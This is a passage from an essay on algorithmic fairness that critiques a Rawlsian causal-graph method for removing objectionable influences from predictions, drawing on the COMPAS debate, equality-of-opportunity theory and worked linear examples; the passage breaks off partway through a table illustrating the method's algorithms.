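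A Rawlsian procedure is meant to let people accept its results without inspecting each one, and this purpose determines what the procedure needs. A society that fills its jobs through open competition needs public rules, because without them workers could not know what a day's work would earn and would have no settled claim to the wage. It also has to provide schooling and other background conditions before the competition starts, because a child who never learned to read can enter under the same rules as everyone else and have no real chance. Even if the society does this well for one generation, the winners can use their earnings to buy their children a lead that the public schools can't match. So it also needs a permanent way to correct such advantages, such as an inheritance tax that helps pay for those schools, and it has to keep using it even when nobody has cheated.

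## Whether a prediction can be a matter of pure procedure

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues explain why they look for fairness in the process behind the data. They argue that there is no agreed criterion for a fair prediction, and that where no criterion exists, the justice of an outcome has to come from the procedure that produced it. For a prediction, they take that procedure to be the data-generating process.

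Several disagreements about fairness support the claim that a criterion is missing. Researchers have proposed measures of fairness that are not all compatible. Members of the public disagree about which measure to use, and philosophers disagree about what a society should try to equalise. The conflict between measures deserves the closest look because it is a mathematical result, which discussion could not remove.

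### Why the measures conflict

The best-known case involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes the tool, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from this equal reliability, because the two groups reoffend at different rates.

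The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group. A "positive" is a person whom the tool rates high-risk.

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates high-risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rates low-risk.

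The following equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula for the false positive rate follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1−FNR) × pN of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1−PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one mistake for every four correct ratings. Multiplying the number of correct high-risk ratings by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

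Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two invented groups of 1,000 people, and that only the base rates differ:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
| Rated high-risk, reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high-risk, do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Rated low-risk, reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Rated low-risk, do not reoffend | 400 | 760 |
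| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. The designers could close this gap by raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20, but the tool would then wrongly rate 160 people in group B high-risk. Only half of group B's 320 high-risk ratings would be correct, compared with four-fifths of group A's.

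The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if everyone rated high-risk reoffends, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. Neither condition held in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, where 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With the invented tool's PPV and FNR, those base rates would give false positive rates of about 0.21 for black defendants and 0.13 for white defendants.

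### A standard for mistakes

The equation proves that an imperfect tool can't satisfy every measure when base rates differ, but one of the measures may still be correct. Similarly, when two witnesses give incompatible accounts of a robbery, one of them may still be right. Disagreement among the public or among philosophers is no better evidence that there is no correct answer.

Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, note that philosophers apply the idea of pure procedural justice where no prior definition of a just outcome is available, and also, more loosely, where people disagree about the definition, sometimes reasonably. On the looser reading, disagreement about fairness measures might be enough for the idea to apply. But that disagreement would support a procedure that people could accept as a way of settling it, such as a vote or a negotiation.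 The schooling and hiring decisions behind the refused applicant's file are not such a procedure, because nobody adopted them to settle what a bank owes its applicants.

The equation is also problematic as evidence that no independent criterion exists, because an analyst cannot count false positives without a record of who reoffended or, in lending, who repaid. Repayment is a standard that can be stated without mentioning the bank's model, so a prediction looks like a case of imperfect procedural justice, as a criminal trial is. Cangiotti and Loi classify decisions based on statistical predictions this way and set pure procedural justice aside.

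Their own proof helps to separate the question of what counts as a mistake from the question of how mistakes should be shared out, which the fairness debate tends to confuse. They ask whether a procedure could give all equally deserving people the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their other characteristics. A fixed rule that convicts some innocent defendants and acquits others cannot do this. The ones it convicts lose their cases because of a particular combination of facts, perhaps a nervous manner and a hungry judge. If we put the innocent defendants with this combination in one group and all other innocent defendants in another, the chance of conviction is 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second. A procedure that makes mistakes can guarantee equal chances across every such grouping only if it has a random element or convicts everybody or nobody. This doesn't cast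 doubt on whether the defendants are innocent, so people can have a clear standard for what counts as a mistake and still have no satisfactory way to share mistakes out.

Unlike a trial, a lending decision concerns a future event, repayment, which cannot happen if the bank refuses the loan. One person's repayment also cannot show whether a score of 70 percent was right. But the bank can check its scores across many borrowers, since about 70 of every 100 with that score should repay. The independent criterion therefore exists, although it is easier to apply to the model's record than to a single applicant.

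### One measure of fair scoring

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch denies that the competing measures of fairness are equally good. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that procedural fairness has a single formal criterion, which is that a model's predictions should be equally reliable for every demographic group. A high-risk rating should be correct equally often in each group, and so should a low-risk rating. In 2023 he defended a criterion based on error rates, which he now considers a mistake.

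One of Hinsch's arguments concerns what a decision-maker can know. The false positive rate describes people who are already known to be harmless or creditworthy, and a bank that knew this would not need a model. The bank needs to know the chance that a particular refusal is mistaken, given everything it knows, including the model's prediction. Hinsch also argues that unequal error rates are ambiguous, because they may result from a model that works badly for one group or merely from different base rates. We have to look at the predictive values to find out which. He also worries that if regulators accept both kinds of measure, companies will go "fairness shopping" and pick whichever suits their interests.

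The invented tool does not fully meet Hinsch's criterion. Its high-risk ratings are correct 80 percent of the time in both groups, but its low-risk ratings are correct for 400 of 500 people in group A (80 percent) and 760 of 800 in group B (95 percent). To raise group A's low-risk figure to 95 percent while keeping its high-risk figure at 80 percent, the tool would have to rate 600 people in group A high-risk, 120 of them wrongly. Group A's false positive rate would then rise from 0.20 to 0.24, while group B's stayed at 0.05. In this case, meeting the criterion widens the kind of gap that ProPublica complained about.

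Hinsch considers how this looks to an airline passenger who knows that they are not carrying a bomb. For that passenger, the relevant risk is the false positive rate. Airport staff don't have the passenger's knowledge, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what other people know about themselves. This is convincing for staff dealing with a passenger at the gate, but less so for the officials who choose a screening system. They don't need to know who is innocent on a given day to compare how often different systems stop innocent people from each group. Hinsch does give unequal error rates some weight, as a matter of distributive justice. He asks whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate to what the system achieves, and whether its results fit a just distribution across society.

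With this division, Hinsch would judge the bank differently from Tang and colleagues. The bank's model uses the true chances of repayment, so among applicants who score 70 percent, women and men repay equally often. Chouldechova points out that such scores can still have unequal predictive values once a cut-off is applied, because the two groups' scores are spread differently. But Hinsch allows for tolerable differences, so if the gap were small, he would call the scoring procedurally fair even though women score lower on average. He would place any injustice in the distribution of loans. Tang and colleagues would find the procedure itself unfair, because the process that produced the work histories treated women and men differently.

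If Hinsch is right, the argument from a missing criterion fails at its first step. Even if he is wrong about which measure is best, his critics would have to show that no measure is correct, and the mathematical conflict between measures does not show that.

### From a forecast to a loan

Tang and colleagues could reply that repayment is a poor standard because the label may record injustice. Kuppler and colleagues, in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), give the example of a hospital that wants to offer more treatment to the patients who need it most, and measures need by past spending. Poor patients spend less than rich ones who are equally ill, so their spending understates their need. Cangiotti and Loi likewise distinguish the recorded label, such as an arrest, from the "moral ground truth", the feature that justifies treating people differently.

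The hospital's use of spending to measure medical need is a good reason to distrust labels, but it doesn't make prediction a pure procedure. The records are misleading only because need is the right standard and spending measures it badly. Similarly, forged evidence makes a trial less reliable, but the defendant is still either guilty or innocent.

A stronger reply is that even a perfect forecast would not determine who should get the loan. Kuppler and colleagues treat fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. They discuss four principles for such a rule. Suppose a bank can make ten loans and has a hundred applicants. If it lends according to desert, and takes reliability as the sign of desert, the loans go to the ten applicants most likely to repay. If it lends according to need, they go to the applicants furthest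 from some essential goal, such as a secure home. If it lends according to efficiency, they go to the people whose lives they would improve most. If it lends according to equal treatment, it holds a lottery that gives everyone a 10 percent chance.

Kuppler and colleagues offer no general argument for one of these principles over the others. They expect the institution, politicians, the applicants and the wider public to negotiate the choice. If several lending rules are defensible, a fair political process might legitimately choose one of them, as Rawls's legislature chooses a tax rate within a permitted range. An applicant who met the published conditions would then have a claim to the loan. But this procedure chooses lending rules, and the careers that produced the applicants' files are not part of it.

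The division between prediction and decision also creates a problem for the remedy Tang and colleagues propose. If the bank scored the refused woman as though her sex had not cost her two years of work, her score would rise from 70 to 76 percent and she would get the loan, but her actual chance of repaying would still be 70 percent. Kuppler and colleagues think predictions should be as accurate as possible for everyone, and they see little room for moral debate about them. On their account, a bank that wants to make up for discrimination in hiring should keep the accurate forecast and change its lending rule, for example by accepting lower scores from people whose careers were held back. Tang and colleagues could answer that the 76 percent describes what she would have achieved under fair conditions. That may be a good basis for a decision, but it is not a forecast of what she will do.

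Kuppler and colleagues disagree with Hinsch about what makes a prediction fair. They propose "error fairness", under which the size and direction of a model's errors must not depend systematically on any characteristic of the applicants. This would protect left-handed people as well as women, because an institution that controls access to some good can create a new disadvantaged group by using a model that works badly for its members. They admit that nobody can fully verify error fairness, because some characteristics are never recorded. There are now at least two serious candidates for the criterion of a fair prediction, and choosing between them is an ordinary philosophical task.

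### Which procedure has to be fair

Even if there were no criterion for a fair prediction, the existing procedure would not necessarily make predictions fair. A town may have no standard for which streets to repair first, but that does not make it just for the contractor to start with a cousin's street. Pure procedural justice requires the procedure itself to be fair, which is why Tang and colleagues impose their two requirements on the data-generating process.

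People also disagree about which procedures are fair. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) asked 200 workers on an online platform in the United States which facts about a defendant it was fair to use in predicting reoffending. Most accepted the current charge and the number of earlier offences. Respondents were more doubtful about juvenile records, and gave the lowest ratings to age, sex and race. Very conservative respondents rated the features as fairer than very liberal ones did, and the liberals changed their views more when they learned that a feature would increase the gap in errors between racial groups. If disagreement about results is a reason to abandon a standard for results, this disagreement should count against a standard for procedures. Tang and colleagues concede that their method may be ineffective where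 there is no guidance on which parts of a process are objectionable.

Researchers also disagree about which procedure to examine. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its input features fair to use. If 160 of 200 people approve of using both education and work history, the bank's model scores 0.80. Adding a feature can never raise the basic version of this score, and a model that uses no information scores 1. In tests on COMPAS records and data from New York police stops, models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people, but they were less accurate. Age, for instance, was very informative but widely considered unfair to use.

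In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that a list of a model's inputs does not show how the model uses them. On the COMPAS data, they found that models trained with race among their inputs showed no clear bias towards either group in how they reached their predictions. They prefer to ask whether a model treats similar people from different groups similarly. Their test matches 100 people from one group with the most similar people from the other, and uses a program to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. If the two sets of contributions differ by more than chance would explain, the model fails.

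This kind of test can detect unfairness that comparing outcomes would miss. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group and who both get loans. The model penalises one heavily for debt and rewards the other generously for income, so it treats them unequally even though the outcome is the same. They trace the concern with fair reasoning partly to Rawls, although by procedure they mean the model's reasoning, not the history behind the data. They also warn that explanations produced after training can't certify that a model is fair, because a developer can build a discriminatory model that yields innocent-looking explanations.

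The bank's model would do well on both tests. Its inputs are education and work history, which many people would accept. If we match the refused woman with a man who also has four years of education and four years of work, the model gives both the same score for the same reasons. Neither test can detect that she would have more years of work if employers had not passed her over. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* found the same limit in its experiments, where models that applied the same reasoning to both groups still produced unequal results if their training data were biased. When the researchers instead trained models to give both groups equal results, the models' reasoning began to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias in the data.

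These findings support Tang and colleagues' decision to look further back than the model, but they do not show that the data-generating process is the only procedure that matters. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies Rawls's idea to a quite different procedure, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards for several parties. It appeals to pure procedural justice to argue that a fair choice should arise from the parties themselves, without an outside standard for the rewards. Legal scholars would take a broader view still. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji consider the usual machine learning sense of "procedural fairness" too narrow, and want researchers to examine the system around an algorithm and how people use it.

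Changing the bank example shows why the wider view is needed. Suppose that employers treat women and men alike, so that nothing in the data-generating process is objectionable, but the bank adds a rule that lowers every woman's score by six points. A woman with a true chance of 76 percent would score 70 and be denied the loan. Or suppose that her score is correct, but the bank mixes up two files and gives her no way to report the error. In both cases she has a complaint about procedure that no change to the data-generating process would resolve.

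## Fair equality of opportunity as a requirement

Tang and colleagues impose two requirements on the data-generating process. The first is fair equality of opportunity, which means that people who are equally talented and willing have equal prospects. It is easy to confuse with careers open to talents and luck egalitarianism, which are related ideals.

Suppose the bank advertises a traineeship and fills it by a written test. Clara and Dan have the same native talent for the work and desire to do it. Clara's parents are doctors and paid for tutors. Dan's parents are cleaners, and his school went two years without a mathematics teacher. Clara scores 82, Dan scores 67, and the bank hires Clara.

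The bank has met the ideal of careers open to talents, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* also calls formal equality of opportunity. Under this ideal, anyone may apply, selectors judge applications on merit, and the best-qualified applicant gets the post. The entry extends the ideal to investment loans, which banks should grant according to expected profit. If the bank in the earlier example followed this rule, the woman who scored 70 percent would have no complaint.

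Fair equality of opportunity also covers what happened before the test. The same entry describes a society with a hereditary warrior class, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Reformers open the class to anyone who passes an examination in military skill, but only the children of the rich pass, because everyone else is too poorly nourished to train. Better food, scholarships and village coaches would give other children a real chance. Rawls's principle requires a society to continue such measures until class makes no difference to the prospects of equally talented and willing people.

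A third applicant, Eli, went to Clara's school and worked as hard as she did, but has less native talent and scores 60. Fair equality of opportunity allows Eli to have a smaller chance of the post than Clara has. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages that people did not bring on themselves, such as having less native talent. *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare* (Arneson, 1989) defends a view of this kind, on which people may end up worse off through voluntary risks or negligence but should otherwise have equal opportunity for welfare.

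| Ideal | Does Dan have a complaint? | Does Eli have a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Careers open to talents | No | No |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Yes, about his schooling | Not about his chance of the post |
| Luck egalitarianism | Yes | Yes, if his lack of talent leaves him worse off |

Rawls also regarded native talent as morally arbitrary. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (Lindblom, 2018) explains that Rawls used fair equality of opportunity to deal with social luck and the difference principle to limit the inequalities that come from natural talent.

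Rawls's definition mentions class, not sex, but he also applied the principle to women. Lindblom quotes him as saying that family law needs special provisions so that the burden of bearing and raising children does not fall more heavily on women and undermine fair equality of opportunity. The refused loan applicant could therefore appeal to the principle if an unequal share of childcare kept her out of work for two years.

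### Equal opportunity as a measure of outcomes

Early translations of the ideal into machine learning tested a model's results. Hardt and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure called equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In lending, this rate is the share of people who would repay whom the bank approves, and it must be the same in every group:

P(approved | would repay, woman) = P(approved | would repay, man)

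If the bank approves 120 of the 200 women who would repay and 160 of the 200 men who would, the approval rates are 0.60 and 0.80. The bank could close the gap by lowering the cut-off for women until it approves 160 of the 200 women who would repay.

Tang and colleagues see the intuition behind Rawls's principle in this measure, but it compares people who would repay now, after schools and employers have already affected them. It leaves out a woman who would have become a reliable borrower if employers had hired her, just as it would leave out Dan if the bank counted only people who scored above 75. In this respect, the measure is closer to careers open to talents than to Rawls's principle.

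Heidari and colleagues (2019) set a more general condition, that people of equal effort should face the same distribution of benefit in every group:

P(benefit | effort, group) = P(benefit | effort)

People who make the same effort must have the same chance of benefiting, whatever their group, though luck may still give them different outcomes. How demanding this condition is depends on what counts as effort. If effort means being someone who would repay a loan, the condition requires equal approval rates across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would not. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, lists this rule, known as equalised odds, among the field's founding constraints. The measure of Hardt and colleagues applies the rule only to people who would repay. If effort instead means hours of study, applying the condition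 involves comparing Dan with Clara, which reveals the difference between their schools. This version can therefore come much closer to Rawls, provided that someone can measure effort.

Later researchers have paid more attention to how a model or a society produces its results. One method in Ferrara's thesis tests a model's reasoning by training a second program to guess people's group from explanations of the model's decisions, and the model fails if the guesses are better than chance. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) apply fair equality of opportunity mainly to hiring and the difference principle to loans. They say people usually read fair equality of opportunity causally in hiring, so that socio-economic status must have no effect on a person's chances. This division fits Rawls's wording better than applying fair equality of opportunity to every prediction,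 because Rawls attaches the principle to "offices and positions".

Causal measures of fairness had appeared by 2017. They estimate how much a protected feature influences an outcome along particular paths through a causal graph. Tang and colleagues also take a causal approach but argue that these measures can damage the process they are meant to make fair.

### Requirement I and the linear example

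Tang and colleagues call their version of the principle Requirement I. Most of it repeats Rawls's definition, but they add that "arbitrary contingencies" should not influence equality of opportunity. They base their criticism of earlier methods on this addition.

Their illustration is a model with five variables, which they take from earlier work on causal fairness. A is the protected feature and Y is the outcome. The example leaves C, M and L abstract, but in Tang and colleagues' graph for UCI Adult the letters stand for sex (A), age and native country (C), marital status (M), education (L) and income (Y). These equations generate the data:

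- A = 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise
- C = chance
- M = θ(A→M)A + θ(C→M)C + constant + chance
- L = θ(A→L)A + θ(C→L)C + θ(M→L)M + constant + chance
- Y = θ(A→Y)A + θ(C→Y)C + θ(M→Y)M + θ(L→Y)L + constant + chance

Each coefficient θ gives the strength of one edge. The chance terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

Suppose that an analyst objects to the direct influence of sex on income and to its influence through marital status. Three routes are then objectionable: A→Y, A→M→Y and A→M→L→Y. In a linear model, the influence along a route is the product of its coefficients, and the influence along several routes is the sum of these products. This gives the path-specific effect:

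PSE = θ(A→Y) + θ(A→M)[θ(M→Y) + θ(L→Y)θ(M→L)]

If the coefficients were θ(A→Y) = 2, θ(A→M) = 2, θ(M→Y) = 1, θ(L→Y) = 2 and θ(M→L) = 0.5, changing A from 0 to 1 would raise Y by 2 + 2 × (1 + 1) = 6 along the objectionable routes. The formula omits the route A→L→Y because the analyst accepts it.

Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) distinguish between variables that pass on the influence of a protected feature in an acceptable way, which they call resolving variables, and proxies, which do so unjustifiably. M is not a resolving variable here, so they require two things of the fitted model:

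θ(A→Y) = 0 and θ(M→Y) + θ(L→Y)θ(M→L) = 0

The second equation fixes only a combination of coefficients. For M→Y, L→Y and M→L, the values −1, 2 and 0.5 satisfy it, as do −0.6, 1.2 and 0.5, since −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 and −0.6 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0. In Tang and colleagues' example, fitting under these constraints did not give a unique answer, so they report two fits.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) treat the path-specific effect as a single quantity and keep it close to zero. One way to do this is to set θ(A→Y) = θ(A→M) = 0, as Tang and colleagues do.

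Tang and colleagues then compared each fitted coefficient with the true one, using the relative deviation (fitted − true)/|true|. The edge C→Y is neutral and neither method treats it as unfair, but its coefficient differed from the true value in all three fits, by different amounts.

### Why neutral coefficients move

A smaller invented example shows how this happens. Leave out L, let A equal 1 for half the population, and give C and the chance term in M a variance of 1. The true process is:

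- M = 2A + C + chance
- Y = 2A + 3C + M + chance

The path-specific effect is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. With a very large data set, ordinary least squares would give these coefficients:

| | True process | Constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues | Nabi and Shpitser's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→M | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A→Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| M→Y | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C→Y | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Path-specific effect | 4 | 0 | 0 |

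The constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues remove both A and M from the equation for Y. C previously raised Y by 3 directly and by another 1 through M. Without M in the equation, the coefficient on C includes both effects and rises from 3 to 4, a deviation of +33 percent.

Nabi and Shpitser's condition removes A but keeps M. People with A = 1 tend to have a higher M, so M partly substitutes for A. Subtracting C from M leaves 2A plus chance, and the best linear estimate of A from this remainder has a slope of 0.25. Since A used to raise Y by 2, the coefficient on M rises by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. M also contains C, so the coefficient on C falls by the same 0.5, a deviation of −17 percent.

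Tang and colleagues raise two objections to shifts of this kind. First, the edge C→Y was judged acceptable at its original strength, and it may not be acceptable at another. Second, if different methods with the same aim produce different strengths, there is no obvious reason to prefer one of them. They conclude that the shifts are arbitrary and violate Requirement I. This is the first form of disguised procedural unfairness, in which a fairness fix alters neutral components of the process. Their method avoids it by fitting the model without fairness constraints and changing only what enters the objectionable edges. They also suggest that users of existing methods could estimate the effects along all neutral routes and keep these close to their unconstrained values, although this would be technically harder.

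Different coefficients can still produce the same prediction. When Tang and colleagues apply Nabi and Shpitser's method, they average over simulated values of M instead of using each person's own value. In the small example, the simulated M rises by 1 for each unit of C, so each unit of C adds 2.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 4 to the prediction. The constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues also give 4, so the two methods make the same prediction for everyone even though they give the edge C→Y different coefficients. With L in the model, their predictions can differ.

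Both methods still assign 4 to C, although its direct edge contributes only 3. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the analyst objects to. If employers wrongly favour married people, the step from M to Y is objectionable for everyone, so C should gain nothing through it and the right figure is 3. If the step is acceptable and the only problem is that sex affects income through it, C may keep its influence through M, and 4 is right. Tang and colleagues decide edge by edge what is objectionable, whereas the earlier methods are applied to whole routes from the protected feature. Some of the seemingly arbitrary drift may therefore reflect this difference in judgment.

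### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Rawls regards the luck of birth, such as having rich parents, as arbitrary from a moral point of view. When a coefficient moves from 3 to 2.5 because an engineer chose one constraint over another, the change is arbitrary in a different sense, because there is no good reason for it. The change favours people from a particular class only if C happens to be related to class. Requirement I uses the same phrase for both, but Rawls's argument about birth does not automatically extend to side effects of estimation.

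The ideal of careers open to talents is a better basis for the criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hiring on a whim violates that ideal even when the employer has no prejudice against any group. An applicant who loses a loan because of an unexplained shift in how the model weighs age has a similar complaint, though a weaker one, because the bank applies the same shifted coefficient to everyone.

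In UCI Adult the two meanings can overlap, because C includes native country. A constraint that gives more weight to birthplace strengthens the influence of an accident of birth. But a Rawlsian would question classifying the edge from native country to income as neutral.

### Neutral edges and existing society

Under Requirement I, an engineer should leave neutral edges as they appear in the data, but Rawls's principle can require a society to change its schools, its health care and the rules under which families raise children. Suppose we add parents' income to the bank's graph, with an edge to education. If an analyst classes this edge as neutral, Dan's background will continue to lower his scores. If the analyst classes it as objectionable, the model can adjust his score, but his school will still have no mathematics teacher. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp similarly point out that measures of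 an AI system do not capture the education and extra support that equality of opportunity also demands.

Tang and colleagues can answer that an edge counts as neutral only if somebody judges it unproblematic, and they want ethics committees and social scientists to help make that judgment. They also allow objectionable edges to start from any variable, so an analyst can object to the effect of parents' income on schooling.

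This reply deals with careless labelling, but a problem remains even when an edge is correctly labelled acceptable. Suppose that only a quarter of children can afford to finish secondary school, and that employers pay people who did so $20,000 a year more than others. Few people would object to employers paying more for education. If the government made secondary school free, far more people would finish it, and the extra pay might fall to $8,000. The $20,000 is therefore an accurate estimate for an unjust society, and a model that preserves it preserves a pay gap whose size depended on most children being unable to finish school.

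The method of Tang and colleagues relies on causal modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism in the graph leaves the others as they were. They limit this assumption to static settings and acknowledge that it may fail where there is feedback. Large reforms to schooling produce feedback through wages and the next generation's upbringing. Keeping neutral coefficients at their fitted values can stop a fairness method from introducing new distortions, but it can't show what those coefficients would be under fair equality of opportunity.

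### Finding the equally talented

Under Requirement I, people who are equally talented and willing should have the same prospects. Tang and colleagues test the requirement by comparing fitted coefficients with true ones. None of the five variables in the linear example measures talent or willingness, and the comparison does not require identifying equally talented people. The test therefore covers only the clause they added about arbitrary contingencies.

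Better data would help only up to a point, because the idea of equal native talent is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary society of two people, Smith and Jones, that can afford only one kind of schooling. Jones would end up with the higher earnings prospects under an intensive programme, and Smith would under a relaxed one. Which of them has more talent therefore depends on the programme chosen. The entry proposes a looser standard, that people with similar capacities to develop skills should not end up with very different results. An engineer could try to apply this standard, but would still need evidence of how people would have responded to schooling they never had.

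Willingness raises a similar difficulty. In another of the entry's examples, a society teaches boys to want demanding careers and teaches girls not to. Equally talented girls then become homemakers and shop assistants, but this outcome satisfies the principle as formulated because the girls are less willing. One possible remedy is to rank effort within each group, so that a girl who works harder than 90 percent of girls counts as equal to a boy who works harder than 90 percent of boys. But this assumes that any difference in average effort between the groups comes from upbringing.

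### Arneson's critique and Lindblom's reply

Richard Arneson, who wrote the 2015 version of that encyclopedia entry, had attacked the principle itself in *Against Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (1999). Lindblom quotes three charges from this paper: that the principle is too weak because it overlooks ambition stunted by upbringing, that it is too strong because it condemns harmless discrimination, and that it compromises with meritocracy at the expense of the worst off.

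Lindblom answers the charge of weakness by appealing to the rest of Rawls's theory, which holds that the basic structure of society shapes people's aims and aspirations as well as their opportunities. A society that discourages girls from seeking careers therefore already violates the principle, properly understood. This defence of Rawls is convincing, but it does not automatically extend to Requirement I, which uses his formula without the surrounding theory. To extend it, an analyst would have to add ambition to the graph and judge whether the edge from sex to ambition is objectionable.

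Arneson's charge about meritocracy is that, because Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, a society seems obliged to spend money on even the smallest improvement in opportunity before it helps the poorest. Arneson imagines a society in which talented children of the upper middle class have slightly worse prospects than equally talented children of the very rich. Under Rawls's ranking, that society would have to correct this difference before raising the incomes of people at the bottom.

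Lindblom distinguishes two claims that Arneson conflates: that the best-qualified person should get the job, and that talented people deserve to be better off. Rawls accepts only the first, because the difference principle, not merit, determines how much each job pays. On priorities, Lindblom follows the philosopher Thomas Pogge in distinguishing the design of an ideal from its implementation. A just society would satisfy fair equality of opportunity first, but a government in an unjust society may help the very poor before it corrects a minor inequality of opportunity. This avoids the worst result of Arneson's example, but it makes the ranking much less useful as a guide to policy, since officials must decide for themselves when an inequality of opportunity is minor.

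The objection that the principle is too strong matters most for prediction, because one of Arneson's examples involves judging individuals by facts about their group. An employer at a ski resort prefers Norwegian applicants to equally skilled applicants of Asian ancestry because of statistics about the two groups. Arneson thinks this need not be wrong, since people always have to judge others on limited evidence. Lindblom replies that the need for such judgments sometimes excuses the person who makes them but does not make them just. Lindblom holds that fair equality of opportunity is meant to secure people's standing as free and equal citizens, and that discrimination is unjust when it undermines that standing, as a preference for light skin often has and a preference for large toes would not.

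Lindblom's reading would change which edges count as objectionable. Tang and colleagues give the example of a process that favours tall people without a justifiable reason. They treat the edge from height as objectionable even though height is not a protected feature. On Lindblom's reading, whether the edge is objectionable would also depend on whether short people have a lower standing in society. An analyst could use the bank's records to find out how height affects loans, but would need other evidence to decide whether short people are treated as equals.

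## How objectionable steps are taken out of the model

Once an analyst has decided which edges carry unfair influence, the model has to predict without that influence. In a linear model, the obvious way is to fit every coefficient without a fairness constraint and then set those on the objectionable edges to zero. This leaves the neutral coefficients at their fitted values, so it avoids the shifts that constrained fitting causes. Tang and colleagues consider this approach first but reject it as a general method because many models have no separate coefficient for each edge.

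### Why deleting coefficients is not enough

Deletion works when a model adds up a separate contribution from each cause. The contributions need not be linear. In Y = 2A + C², the analyst can still drop 2A and keep C². Suppose instead that an employer's pay scale, in thousands of dollars, is

Pay = 10 × A × C

where C is a person's skill level and A is 1 for women and 2 for men. A woman with skill level 3 earns $30,000, and a man with the same skill earns $60,000. The coefficient 10 belongs both to the objectionable edge from sex to pay and to the neutral edge from skill to pay. Setting it to zero removes both, and everyone's predicted pay falls to nothing. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, and Tang and colleagues see no principled way to sort a network's parameters into objectionable and neutral ones.

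The analyst can avoid the problem by leaving the formula alone and entering the same value of A for everyone. With A = 2, the woman and the man both have a predicted pay of $60,000, and skill still affects pay. But the size of that effect depends on the chosen value, since one more level of skill adds $20,000 when A is 2 and only $10,000 when A is 1. Tang and colleagues say that their method keeps neutral components intact. In a model like this one, it keeps the fitted formula intact but not the effect of skill on a particular woman's pay.

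Deletion involves a hidden choice even in a linear model, because removing the coefficient on A gives the same predictions as entering A = 0 for everyone. Deletion therefore treats everyone as a woman if the analyst coded women as 0, or as a man if the analyst coded men as 0. The coding is chosen for convenience, but it can determine who clears a fixed cut-off. Tang and colleagues make the choice explicit by requiring a reference point, a fixed value that the analyst feeds into an objectionable edge in place of the person's own value.

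### The two algorithms

Tang and colleagues set out their method as two algorithms. Algorithm 2 covers the whole graph:

1. Sort the nodes so that each one comes after its direct causes. This is always possible because the graph has no loops.
2. For each node that has direct causes, fit a model that predicts the node from them, with no fairness constraint.
3. Go through the nodes in order, using Algorithm 1 to choose the inputs for each fitted model, until the last one gives the predicted outcome.

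Algorithm 1 deals with one node and its direct causes. It begins by asking whether anyone knows how the unfair mechanism ought to work. If an audit showed that an employer adds exactly five points for being tall, the analyst could replace the scoring formula with one that omits them. Such knowledge is rare, so the analyst usually has to leave the mechanism as it is and change its inputs. For each input, the analyst takes the first of these options that applies:

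- If the edge from the input to the node is objectionable, use the reference point for that edge.
- If a reference point has already changed something upstream of the input, use the value that the model now predicts for the input.
- Otherwise, use the value recorded in the person's file.

An input to a node can't be both objectionable and neutral, because only one edge runs from the input to the node. Tang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a graph in which A and C are the starting variables, X1 to X4 lie in between, and Y is the outcome. The objectionable edges are A→X2, X1→X4, A→Y, X1→Y and X2→Y.

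| Node | Inputs to its fitted model |
|---|---|
| X1 | None needed, since X1 keeps its recorded value |
| X2 | Reference point for A; recorded C and X1 |
| X3 | Recorded C; recomputed X2 |
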